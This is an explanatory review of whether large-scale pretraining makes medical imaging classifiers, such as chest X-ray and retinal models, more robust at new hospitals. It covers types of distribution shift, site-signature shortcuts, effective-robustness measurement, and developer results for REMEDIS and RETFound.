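# Whether large-scale pretraining makes medical imaging models robust to distribution shift

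## Pretrained medical imaging models and the problem of new hospitals

Medical image classifiers, nearly all of which are neural networks, take an image such as a chest X-ray or a retinal photograph and return a score for each of several diagnoses. Developers train them on images labelled with a diagnosis, then test them on images held back from training. An internal test set comes from the same source as the labelled training data, while an external test set comes from a hospital or dataset that supplied none of that data. Classifiers often perform worse on external test sets, which matters because almost every hospital that buys a classifier is external in this sense.

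As a remedy, several research groups have recently proposed training a network on a very large collection of images, usually without diagnoses attached, and then adapting it to a particular task. Such networks are usually called foundation models, and developers often claim that they work more reliably at new hospitals. Whether this is plausible depends on why models fail there.

### What changes between hospitals

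A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) sorts these shifts by the step at which they arise. In the notation used here, Z is the patient's actual anatomy, X is the image and Y is the label. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X|Z), where the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner or the protocol differs. Population shift is a change in P(Z), the mix of patients. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the share of patients with the disease. Annotation shift is a change in P(Y|X), where the same image gets a different label.

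All four appeared in one early study of pneumonia detection. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

- Acquisition differed even inside Mount Sinai, where the wards used machines from one manufacturer and the emergency department machines from another, whose images sat in the archive with black and white inverted.
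- The patient mix differed because most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, many too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient.
- Prevalence ran from 34.2% at Mount Sinai to 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.
- Label definitions explain some of that gap. The software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sites applied.

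These shifts need different fixes. If only prevalence has changed, a hospital can often rescale the model's outputs, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that this recalibration assumes no other shift is present. A change in label definition may require relabelling. Pretraining on images alone probably wouldn't help with differences in what radiologists write down, so any benefit should appear mainly when scanners or patients change.

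### The pneumonia study

The usual performance measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by the threshold a hospital chooses for flagging a case.

Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both, and tested each version on patients who were not in its training data.

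| Training hospital | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Three of the five external results were significantly worse than the internal ones. The two exceptions came from testing the single-hospital models in Indiana, where the test set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a real loss in performance could easily have gone undetected.

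The jointly trained model's score of 0.931 on the pooled test set overstates the gain from pooling data, because the model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Ranking patients solely by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the pooled set. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in that set came from Mount Sinai and roughly eight in ten of the other cases came from the NIH, so in a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia usually came from the hospital with the higher rate. A network that can identify the hospital can therefore achieve most of the pooled score without detecting disease in the lungs.

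A separate network trained to identify the hospital each image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Information that reveals where an image was made is called a site signature. Part of this signature came from the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but in a sample of 100 NIH images, on average, 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

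Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the total number of patients and the overall pneumonia rate fixed. With 5% pneumonia at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the model scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana estimates have wide margins of error, but the widening gap is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the disease. The site signature was present in both cases, but it did little apparent harm when the two hospitals had the same pneumonia rate and it therefore did not predict the diagnosis.

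### How large the loss is in later models

Later supervised models often show the same weakness, though estimates of its size vary widely. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven convolutional architectures on each of four public datasets and tested each trained model on the other three. The datasets were ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital and PadChest from Spain. Their DenseNet-161 trained on ChestX-ray14 fell from an average AUROC of 0.921 to 0.723 on PadChest, 0.652 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.516 on CheXpert. The same architecture trained on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.879 to about 0.5 on each of the other three datasets.

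These low figures may be unreliable, because Rafferty and Rajan ran each model with only one random seed and the external results vary widely between similar networks. Of the models trained on MIMIC-CXR, one scored 0.841 on PadChest and another scored 0.485. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were also labelled with the same software, so different label definitions are unlikely to explain why models trained on one dataset did no better than guessing on the other.

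In a newer study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the loss was much milder. The AUROC of a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH data fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on Stanford images and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on images from Hanoi. Panels of radiologists had labelled both external sets, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from reports, and cleaner labels can make an external test easier than the internal one. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) similarly warns that models may have done better on its external NIH cases than on its internal Spanish ones because the organisers had screened the NIH cases for findings and had radiologists confirm them.

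A steady AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a model will detect disease as reliably at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tuned their DenseNet's alarm thresholds on NIH data. At those thresholds, it detected 42% of lung oedema cases at the NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although its AUROC for oedema stayed above 0.82. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a milder decline for a Thai system. Across 13 other hospitals, the system's mean AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.970, while its sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, fell to 67%.

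### Three ways to pretrain

Pretraining aims to produce an encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes the main methods, most of which are self-supervised, meaning that the training task is built from the images themselves and no one needs to provide a diagnosis.

Masked autoencoding uses single images, each cut into small square patches. The training program hides some patches and passes only the visible ones to the encoder. A small second network, the decoder, then tries to reconstruct the hidden patches, and training reduces its error. After training, developers discard the decoder and keep the encoder. RETFound, a model for retinal images, was pretrained this way.

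Self-distillation, the method used by the DINO family, also needs only images, without labels. The program makes several altered views of one image, for instance by cropping it and changing its brightness, and gives different views to two copies of the network. The "student" copy learns to reproduce the output of the "teacher" copy, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. Training produces an encoder that gives similar features to different views of the same image. RAD-DINO applies the method to chest X-rays.

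Image-text contrastive training takes pairs, in radiology usually a scan and its written report, and produces two encoders, one for images and one for text. Training pulls the features of a matching pair together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. If s(i, j) is the similarity between image i and text j in a batch, and τ is a scaling factor, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ],

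which is small when an image lies closer to its own text than to any other text in the batch. A matching term does the same for each text. The best-known general model of this kind, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and CheXzero is a counterpart for chest X-rays. Models trained on images with text are vision-language models.

### Three ways to use the result

A linear probe freezes the encoder and fits a linear classifier to its features, so the score for a disease is a weighted sum of those features. The labelled data determine only the weights. Full fine-tuning continues training the whole network, so the labelled data can also change the features.

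Fine-tuning often improves accuracy. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, found that frozen features from an encoder with 7 billion parameters did worse than fully fine-tuned networks with fewer than 90 million. But fine-tuning also gives one hospital's labels more influence over which image features the model uses.

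Zero-shot classification uses no cases labelled for the finding. A vision-language model compares the image with written descriptions such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and their relative similarity to the image is the score.

### The claim, and a reason to doubt it

Developers claim that a model pretrained on a very large collection of images loses less performance at a new hospital than a conventionally trained one. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) makes this claim in its title. To establish it, the model would need to show effective robustness, meaning that its external performance is higher than its internal performance predicts. Higher accuracy at every hospital would not be enough, because the model could still lose as much performance at a new one.

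Large-scale pretraining could make an encoder more robust by exposing it to many scanners and many kinds of patient, so images from a new hospital should differ less from its training data. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* credits larger and more varied data with producing features that carry over between domains. But a large dataset can still lack variety. MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 X-rays, all from a single medical centre.

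The other argument is that pretraining without diagnoses gives the encoder no label to associate with a shortcut. Patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air around it) often already have a chest drain when they are X-rayed. A supervised network can therefore learn to use the drain as a sign of pneumothorax, whereas a network trained to fill in missing patches has no pneumothorax label to associate with the drain. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that label-free training makes features less sensitive to changes in the images when the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same.

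This second argument seems weaker than the first. Fitting a probe or fine-tuning the network reintroduces labels, and if the features record the drain, the new classifier can use it. For models trained on scans and reports, the premise is false even during pretraining, because the report commonly names the diagnosis.

A more basic reason to doubt that pretraining makes models robust is that an encoder also improves on its pretraining task by capturing regularities unrelated to disease. Information about how a hospital marks its X-rays helps the encoder fill in a hidden corner of one. Two crops of the same image share a scanner and processing, so traces of these help the encoder match the crops, unless the alterations made during training erase them. Reports can also differ in style between hospitals, so an image's origin may help the encoder match it to its report.

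Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Improve Model Generalization and Robustness to Dataset Bias with Bias-regularized Learning*, used a simple network to tell NIH, Stanford and Boston X-rays apart almost perfectly. Rafferty and Rajan did nearly as well with four datasets. In the features that Zech and colleagues examined, the hospital accounted for more variation than pneumonia did. These networks were all supervised, so the results show that site signatures are easy to learn from the pixels, but not whether large-scale pretraining preserves or removes them.

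The "conventional" networks in these comparisons are usually pretrained too. Zech and colleagues' DenseNet started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, as has long been common in medical imaging. Most studies therefore compare two kinds of pretraining. The difference between them can be small even on internal tests. On MIMIC-CXR, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.822 for a network that started from ImageNet weights and 0.827 for the same architecture started from DINOv3, a recent self-distilled model also pretrained without medical images. If a foundation model's performance drops as much at a new hospital as that of an ImageNet-pretrained network, that is evidence against the newer kind of pretraining, but it doesn't show how a network with no pretraining would have done.

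## How to tell robustness from higher accuracy

Comparing two models' external scores doesn't show which is more robust, and neither does comparing how far their performance drops. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical classifiers. The first is right for 80% of internal test images and 75% of external ones, and the second for 90% and 76%. The second has the better external score, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

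The size of a model's performance drop at new hospitals is also an unreliable measure of robustness. A model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 at every hospital, so its performance never drops. A very accurate model may also show only a small drop because it makes few errors at any hospital.

Developers nevertheless tend to offer this kind of evidence. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, including language models. For 33.3% of them, the developers' evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets. Only 9.8% were tested on data from external sites, and 31.4% had no robustness test.

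### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed comparing a model's external score with the score that conventional models of the same internal quality would reach. The calculation starts from a set of baseline models, all trained conventionally on the same labelled data. Each has an internal score x and an external score y. Both scores go through the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and a straight line fitted to the transformed scores gives the predicted external score β(x):

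logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b.

The effective robustness of a new model f is

ρ(f) = external score of f − β(internal score of f).

The transformation is needed because a score can't exceed 1, so a straight line through the raw scores can hold only over a limited range. On the logit scale, an improvement from 0.98 to 0.99 is as large as one from 0.80 to 0.89. Some researchers instead use the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. The two usually give similar predictions.

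Suppose one baseline scores 0.80 internally and 0.70 externally, and another scores 0.90 and 0.82. On the logit scale, the line through them has a slope w of about 0.825 and an intercept b of about −0.296. A model with an internal score of 0.94 has a logit of 2.75, so its predicted external logit is 1.97, or a score of about 0.88. The table applies this line to three imaginary pretrained models.

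| Model | Internal | External | Drop | Predicted external | Effective robustness | External gain over baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Baseline 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained A | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Pretrained B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.82 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Pretrained C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

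Pretrained A has the best external score and a smaller drop than either baseline, but it has no effective robustness. A conventional model with the same internal score of 0.94 should do just as well at the new hospital. Pretrained B scores slightly lower than A externally, but 0.04 higher than expected from its internal score.

The last column shows the external gain over a baseline, which Taori and colleagues call relative robustness. Strictly, the baseline should be the same model without the intervention being tested, which here means the same network trained without pretraining. Effective robustness isn't enough by itself. Pretrained C's performance drops less than its weak internal score predicts, but a hospital would still choose baseline 2 over it.

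A model can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness. Taori and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, the networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 percentage points, but the relative robustness of those with a standard ResNet-50 architecture averaged −8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore consider an intervention useful only if it improves both measures.

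Effective robustness also corrects for external test sets that are easier or harder for every model. The Hanoi X-rays, on which Chapagai and colleagues' network scored higher than it did internally, may be one of the easier sets. Almost any model would look robust on such a set if judged only by its drop in score. But the baselines would also score higher there, which raises the fitted line that a pretrained model has to exceed.

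### The trend in everyday photographs

The measure depends on internal performance predicting external performance well, which it often does for photographs. Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers trained on ImageNet and fitted the line to 78 standard ones. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which had a small and inconsistent effect. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above the line. A network trained on Google's collection of 300 million images scored 1.1 points above it, while another trained on the same collection scored 0.23 points below.

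*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more than 3,000 models and several other kinds of image. The line explained 99.6% of the variation in external accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite images. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the same line. If medical images behave the same way, more labelled cases from the same hospital should raise both internal and external accuracy without adding effective robustness.

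Pretraining on ImageNet often had the same effect. On satellite images, fine-tuned networks fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras they fell on a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above. If they are right, pretraining helps only when its data vary in the same way that the new site differs from the old one.

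Their mathematical model makes the same point more exactly. In medical terms, diseased and healthy images form two round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ and with spread σ. At the new hospital, μ becomes αμ + βΔ and σ becomes γσ, where α, β and γ are constants (this β is unrelated to the prediction β(x) above) and Δ is a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of Δ,

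Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy).

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because, in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. Every such classifier therefore falls close to the same line. A pretrained model can rise well above that line only if the pretraining data contained information about Δ, which is how the new hospital differs.

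OpenAI's CLIP appeared to be a much clearer exception to the trend. Most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP lost 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time and the contrastive loss.

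To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, researchers recovered the original Flickr captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained the same image encoder on these photographs once with captions and the contrastive loss, and once with class labels. The caption-trained models roughly followed the ordinary ImageNet line, so learning from text hadn't made them more robust. Robustness improved substantially only when the training images came from a more diverse source. The number of images probably wasn't the cause, because in earlier experiments, training on a random subset lowered accuracy without changing effective robustness.

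If this carries over to medicine, the number of X-rays in a pretraining collection should matter less for robustness than the range of hospitals, scanners and patients they come from.

### Where the trend is weak or misleading

The only medical dataset in Miller and colleagues' study, Camelyon17-WILDS, did not follow the pattern. It contains small patches of tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. The external patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and the hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan their slides. Networks with 95% internal accuracy had external accuracy ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

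The wide range remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so it wasn't just random variation between runs. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, narrowed the range considerably but didn't remove it. Starting from ImageNet weights didn't strengthen the correlation between internal and external accuracy.

One possible reason is that patches from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so a test set of many thousands of patches may contain far fewer independent cases. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday photographs, by building test sets from altered copies of a few images, and external accuracy became more variable. Another possible reason is that a new stain shifts all of a network's scores in one direction. Accuracy at a fixed threshold could then fall sharply even if the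 network still ranked most tumour patches above most healthy ones.

In medical imaging, comparing one pretrained network with one conventional network can therefore be almost uninformative. On data like Camelyon17-WILDS, a pretrained network could beat a conventional one by 20 points and still be well within the range of scores for conventional networks. A convincing study has to train many baselines and show that the pretrained networks do better than the whole group.

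External accuracy seems more predictable for chest X-rays. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to separate X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none. The training data came from four collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and the external test set was MIMIC-CXR from Boston. Internal and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.86, so a line fitted to them explains only about 74% of the variation in external accuracy. A pretrained model a point or two above that line may therefore not be exceptional.

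Salaudeen and colleagues also showed that a strong overall trend can hide the opposite trend in many patients. They used an optimisation procedure to search for external images on which models that did better on internal data did worse, and found a subset of 55,000 X-rays, 77% of the external set, on which the correlation was −0.60. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest).

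This result doesn't show that better models fail on most patients. The procedure selected images because they gave a negative correlation, although Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the result on models not used in the selection. Correlation also measures how consistent a trend is, not how large the differences between models are. Because the correlation across all images is strongly positive, the differences between models on the 55,000 images must be small compared with those on the remaining 23%. Even so, random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend, and selecting the most frequently misclassified images produced only a weak correlation, so the negative trend is unlikely to reflect only image difficulty or bad labels.

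*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trend can reverse, with external accuracy falling as internal accuracy rises, when the data are noisy and also contain features irrelevant to the task. Both conditions are plausible for chest X-rays, because software extracts their labels and the images carry traces of the site where they were taken.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) argues that the positive trend can be an artefact of external test sets on which shortcuts still work. For example, a model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax may score well at every hospital that uses them, and so fall on or above the line, while missing the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A high external score is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids shortcuts, unless the shortcut's relation to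 the disease changes between the two test sets.

### Complications in medical comparisons

Medical studies rarely have enough baselines to fit a reliable line. On the tissue data, Salaudeen and colleagues needed 610 models before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%. A line through two baselines always fits them perfectly, so its error can't be estimated from the fit. If baseline 2 in the example had scored 0.80 externally instead of 0.82, the prediction for a model at 0.94 would fall from 0.88 to 0.85, and pretrained A would appear to have nearly three points of effective robustness.

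The error is large partly because 0.94 lies outside the range of the baselines. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that the baselines should run from low to high accuracy. One easy way to get such a range is to train the same conventional network on different fractions of the labelled data.

Most medical studies report AUROC, whereas the research on photographs used accuracy. The choice makes little difference in Miller and colleagues' mathematical model. If a classifier's scores for healthy and diseased images follow normal distributions with equal spread, Φ⁻¹(AUROC) is √2 times Φ⁻¹(accuracy) at the threshold halfway between the two means. The transformed AUROCs should then follow a line with the same slope as the transformed accuracies. But real scores may not be normally distributed, so a study should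 check the fit on its own baselines.

Accuracy is a poor measure of robustness when prevalence changes. Consider a pneumonia classifier that detects 60% of cases and correctly clears 95% of patients without pneumonia. Its accuracy would be 83% at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate in Zech and colleagues' data (34.2%) and 95% at the NIH's rate (1.2%), even though it would be equally good at both tasks in each setting.

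Different label definitions are harder to correct for. Taori and colleagues restricted their study to test sets that people had carefully checked, so that an ideal classifier should do about equally well on the original and shifted sets. Medical datasets seldom come with this assurance. If the new hospital counts possible pneumonia as pneumonia, even a perfect pneumonia detector will appear to make errors. The fitted line corrects for this only if the difference in labels lowers all models' scores equally. A vision-language model pretrained on reports written in the new hospital's style might score higher without being better at recognising disease on unfamiliar scans.

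A model can also have high effective robustness in AUROC and still be unsafe at its original threshold. For example, Chapagai and colleagues' network had a good AUROC for lung oedema at Stanford but missed nearly every case at the NIH threshold. Thresholds fail this way when all the scores shift together.

Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, can fail even when the scores don't change. Suppose pneumonia prevalence is 34.2% at one hospital and 1.2% at another, and nothing else differs. By Bayes' rule, an X-ray that correctly received a pneumonia risk of 50% at the first hospital has a risk of only about 2% at the second. AUROC does not show that the model needs recalibrating. Xian and colleagues therefore list robustness to prevalence and robustness to equipment vendors as separate properties.

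The hardest complication is that models pretrained on different data may have no common internal test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. It used ImageNetV2 as the external test. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the internal test set, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when YFCC was. Each group scored low on the other's internal test, which lowered the external score it had to exceed to appear robust.

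Their solution is to use both internal scores, x₁ and x₂, and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit β(x₁, x₂) = w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b.

For CLIP models trained on LAION, a set of image-text pairs from the web, average effective robustness over four external sets fell from 5.96 points to zero. For larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded, the average fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, though these models still scored 7.49 points above the plane on a test of artistic renditions.

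Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no effective robustness, whereas Fang and colleagues had attributed a real gain in robustness to the training data. They disagree largely about what counts as robustness. A chest X-ray model pretrained on data from hospitals resembling the new one may do better there than its score at the fine-tuning hospital predicts. That is useful to the new hospital, but it doesn't show that the model will perform well at a hospital unlike any in its pretraining data.

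Applying the two-set method to medical models would require a labelled test set from the pretraining hospitals as well as one from the fine-tuning hospital. If developers keep their pretraining data private, no one else can do this. Shi and colleagues also warn that an external test set may no longer be external for a model pretrained on a very large collection.

### A design that isolates pretraining

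A study that isolates pretraining has to hold everything else fixed, as Fang and colleagues did when they trained on the same photographs with captions and with labels. The models would share an architecture, a labelled training set and a fine-tuning procedure, and differ only in their starting weights, which would be random, pretrained on ImageNet, or taken from the medical foundation model. Each model would need the same tuning effort, because Miller and colleagues found that weight decay, a routine fine-tuning setting, changed the relation between internal and external accuracy on wildlife photographs.

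The researchers would then train each version several times on each of several fractions of the labelled data. Plotting external against internal performance gives a curve for each set of starting weights. The vertical distance between two curves at a given internal score is the difference in effective robustness. Comparisons are safest within the range of internal scores that both curves cover, because they require no extrapolation.

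The external test sets should come from several hospitals, none of which contributed pretraining data. One hospital is a single example of a shift, however many patients it supplies. At each hospital, the researchers would report AUROC, calibration, and sensitivity and specificity at thresholds fixed on internal data, with separate results for important patient groups. If the model showed effective robustness only in AUROC, it would still need new thresholds before use.

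This design can show that one set of starting weights is better than another, but not why. A medical foundation model may differ from an ImageNet network in the number and variety of its pretraining images, their medical content, and the pretraining method. Separating the effects of these differences requires more pretraining runs, for instance one on X-rays from a single hospital and another on the same number of X-rays from many hospitals, both using the same method.

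Few research groups can afford to repeat large-scale pretraining. A cheaper test is to fine-tune an existing foundation model on fewer and fewer labelled cases until its internal score matches that of a conventional network, then compare the two models on external data. In the worked example, this would mean reducing the labelled data for pretrained A until its internal score fell from 0.94 to 0.90, then checking whether it still scored more than 0.82 at the new hospital.

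## What developers reported on external data

The first evidence that foundation models stay accurate at new hospitals came from their developers. REMEDIS, RETFound, RAD-DINO and RayDINO usually scored higher than the comparison models on images from new places. In some of these tests, however, the new hospital also supplied labelled training data.

### Testing without retraining

*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* introduced REMEDIS, a method from Google researchers that pretrains a network in two stages. The network first learns to classify everyday photographs from JFT-300M, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images. It then trains on unlabelled medical images of the kind it will later classify, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that treats two altered copies of the same image as a matching pair. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tune the network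 on labelled cases.

The closest baseline was also pretrained on JFT-300M and trained on the same labelled cases, but it had no medical pretraining. The table compares the two models before any retraining at the new site. Scores are AUROC, except for skin conditions, where they are the share of cases in which the model's top three guesses included the right condition.

| Task | Training source → new source | JFT baseline | Loss | REMEDIS | Loss |
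|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | US telemedicine → Australian skin cancer clinics | 0.923 → 0.755 | 0.168 | 0.926 → 0.763 | 0.163 |
| Macular oedema | Thailand → Australia | 0.891 → 0.718 | 0.173 | 0.902 → 0.731 | 0.171 |
| Chest X-ray findings | Stanford → NIH | 0.816 → 0.785 | 0.031 | 0.833 → 0.798 | 0.035 |
| Lymph node metastases | Breast cancer → colorectal cancer | 0.916 → 0.791 | 0.125 | 0.954 → 0.876 | 0.078 |
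| Colorectal cancer survival | Graz before 2008 → Graz from 2008 | 0.699 → 0.664 | 0.035 | 0.748 → 0.712 | 0.036 |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | UK → Chicago | 0.869 → 0.711 | 0.158 | 0.870 → 0.725 | 0.145 |

REMEDIS had the higher external score on all six tasks, but on four of them the two networks' losses differed by half a point or less. One of those four, the survival task, used later patients from the same hospital, not patients from a new one.

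The mammography result is the easiest to interpret because REMEDIS and the JFT baseline had almost the same internal score. Higher internal accuracy therefore can't explain REMEDIS's 1.4-point lead on external data. REMEDIS showed slightly more effective robustness than the baseline, at one hospital.

The largest gain was on lymph node metastases, where REMEDIS scored 8.5 points higher than the JFT baseline externally. It also scored 3.8 points higher internally, so some external gain was to be expected. A second baseline, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 0.856 internally and 0.757 externally. A line through the two baselines on the logit scale predicts an external score of about 0.82 for a network with REMEDIS's internal score, which would give REMEDIS five points of effective robustness. But this prediction is an extrapolation, because REMEDIS's internal score is well above those of both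 baselines. If the line had a slope of one from the JFT baseline onwards, the prediction would be 0.878, and REMEDIS, which scored 0.876, would have no effective robustness.

Two baselines are too few to show which slope is right. For macular oedema, the same calculation puts REMEDIS seven points below the line because the baselines' internal scores (0.887 and 0.891) are so close that the slope depends on a tiny difference. The REMEDIS results are good evidence of higher accuracy but weak evidence of effective robustness.

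### Retinal images and the move to UK Biobank

Zhou, Chia and colleagues (2023) introduced RETFound in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images*. They pretrained one version on 904,170 colour photographs of the retina, 90.2% of them from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and 9.8% from Kaggle EyePACS, a public dataset. They pretrained the other on 736,442 optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section, and 85.2% of these came from Moorfields. The Moorfields images came from 37,401 patients with diabetes. Both versions started from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs by masked autoencoding.

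The baselines were unusually well matched. All three shared RETFound's architecture and fine-tuning procedure, and differed only in their pretraining:

- about 14 million everyday photographs with labels;
- about 1.4 million everyday photographs without labels, using masked autoencoding;
- the retinal images alone, using masked autoencoding from scratch.

A shared fine-tuning procedure may still favor some starting weights over others, but this design comes much closer than most to isolating the effect of pretraining.

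For diabetic retinopathy, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one of three public datasets and tested it on the other two. APTOS-2019 and IDRID come from India and MESSIDOR-2 from France, and the images in all three are graded in five stages. RETFound scored highest in every cross-dataset test. After fine-tuning on APTOS-2019, it had an AUROC of 0.943 on that dataset, 0.822 on IDRID and 0.738 on MESSIDOR-2.

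The drop of 20.5 points on MESSIDOR-2 is partly due to a harder test set, since RETFound reached an AUROC of only 0.884 when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on MESSIDOR-2 itself. The remaining drop of almost 15 points is due to the change of dataset, which may include differences in grading. A panel of three specialists graded MESSIDOR-2, but a single clinician may have graded APTOS-2019. The IDRID figure calls for some caution, because the article reports identical AUROCs and confidence intervals for the internal and external tests on IDRID.

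The best baseline on IDRID was the network pretrained on labelled photographs, and the best on MESSIDOR-2 was the one pretrained on unlabelled photographs. RETFound significantly outperformed both. But it had also outperformed the labelled-photograph network on all three internal tests, so its higher accuracy on external data doesn't necessarily mean its accuracy fell less.

The differences reported as "significant" may also not hold for other patients, let alone at other hospitals. Zhou and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from five training runs, and the REMEDIS intervals come from up to ten. These intervals only show how much the score varies between runs on the same test images.

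A harder test was to predict from a retinal image whether a patient would develop a disease elsewhere in the body within three years. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on Moorfields patients and tested them on participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort with different ages, ethnic groups and cameras. With colour photographs, RETFound's internal AUROC was 0.794 for heart failure, 0.754 for stroke, 0.737 for heart attack and 0.669 for Parkinson's disease. In UK Biobank, its AUROC for stroke fell by 0.16, to about 0.59, with colour photographs and by 0.19 with OCT scans.

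RETFound still scored highest in UK Biobank for the other three diseases. For stroke, it did about as well as the network pretrained only on retinal images, which it had significantly outperformed at Moorfields. Its score therefore fell more than that network's. This may be because Moorfields supplied both the labelled data and most of the pretraining images, so pretraining could have helped more at Moorfields than in UK Biobank.

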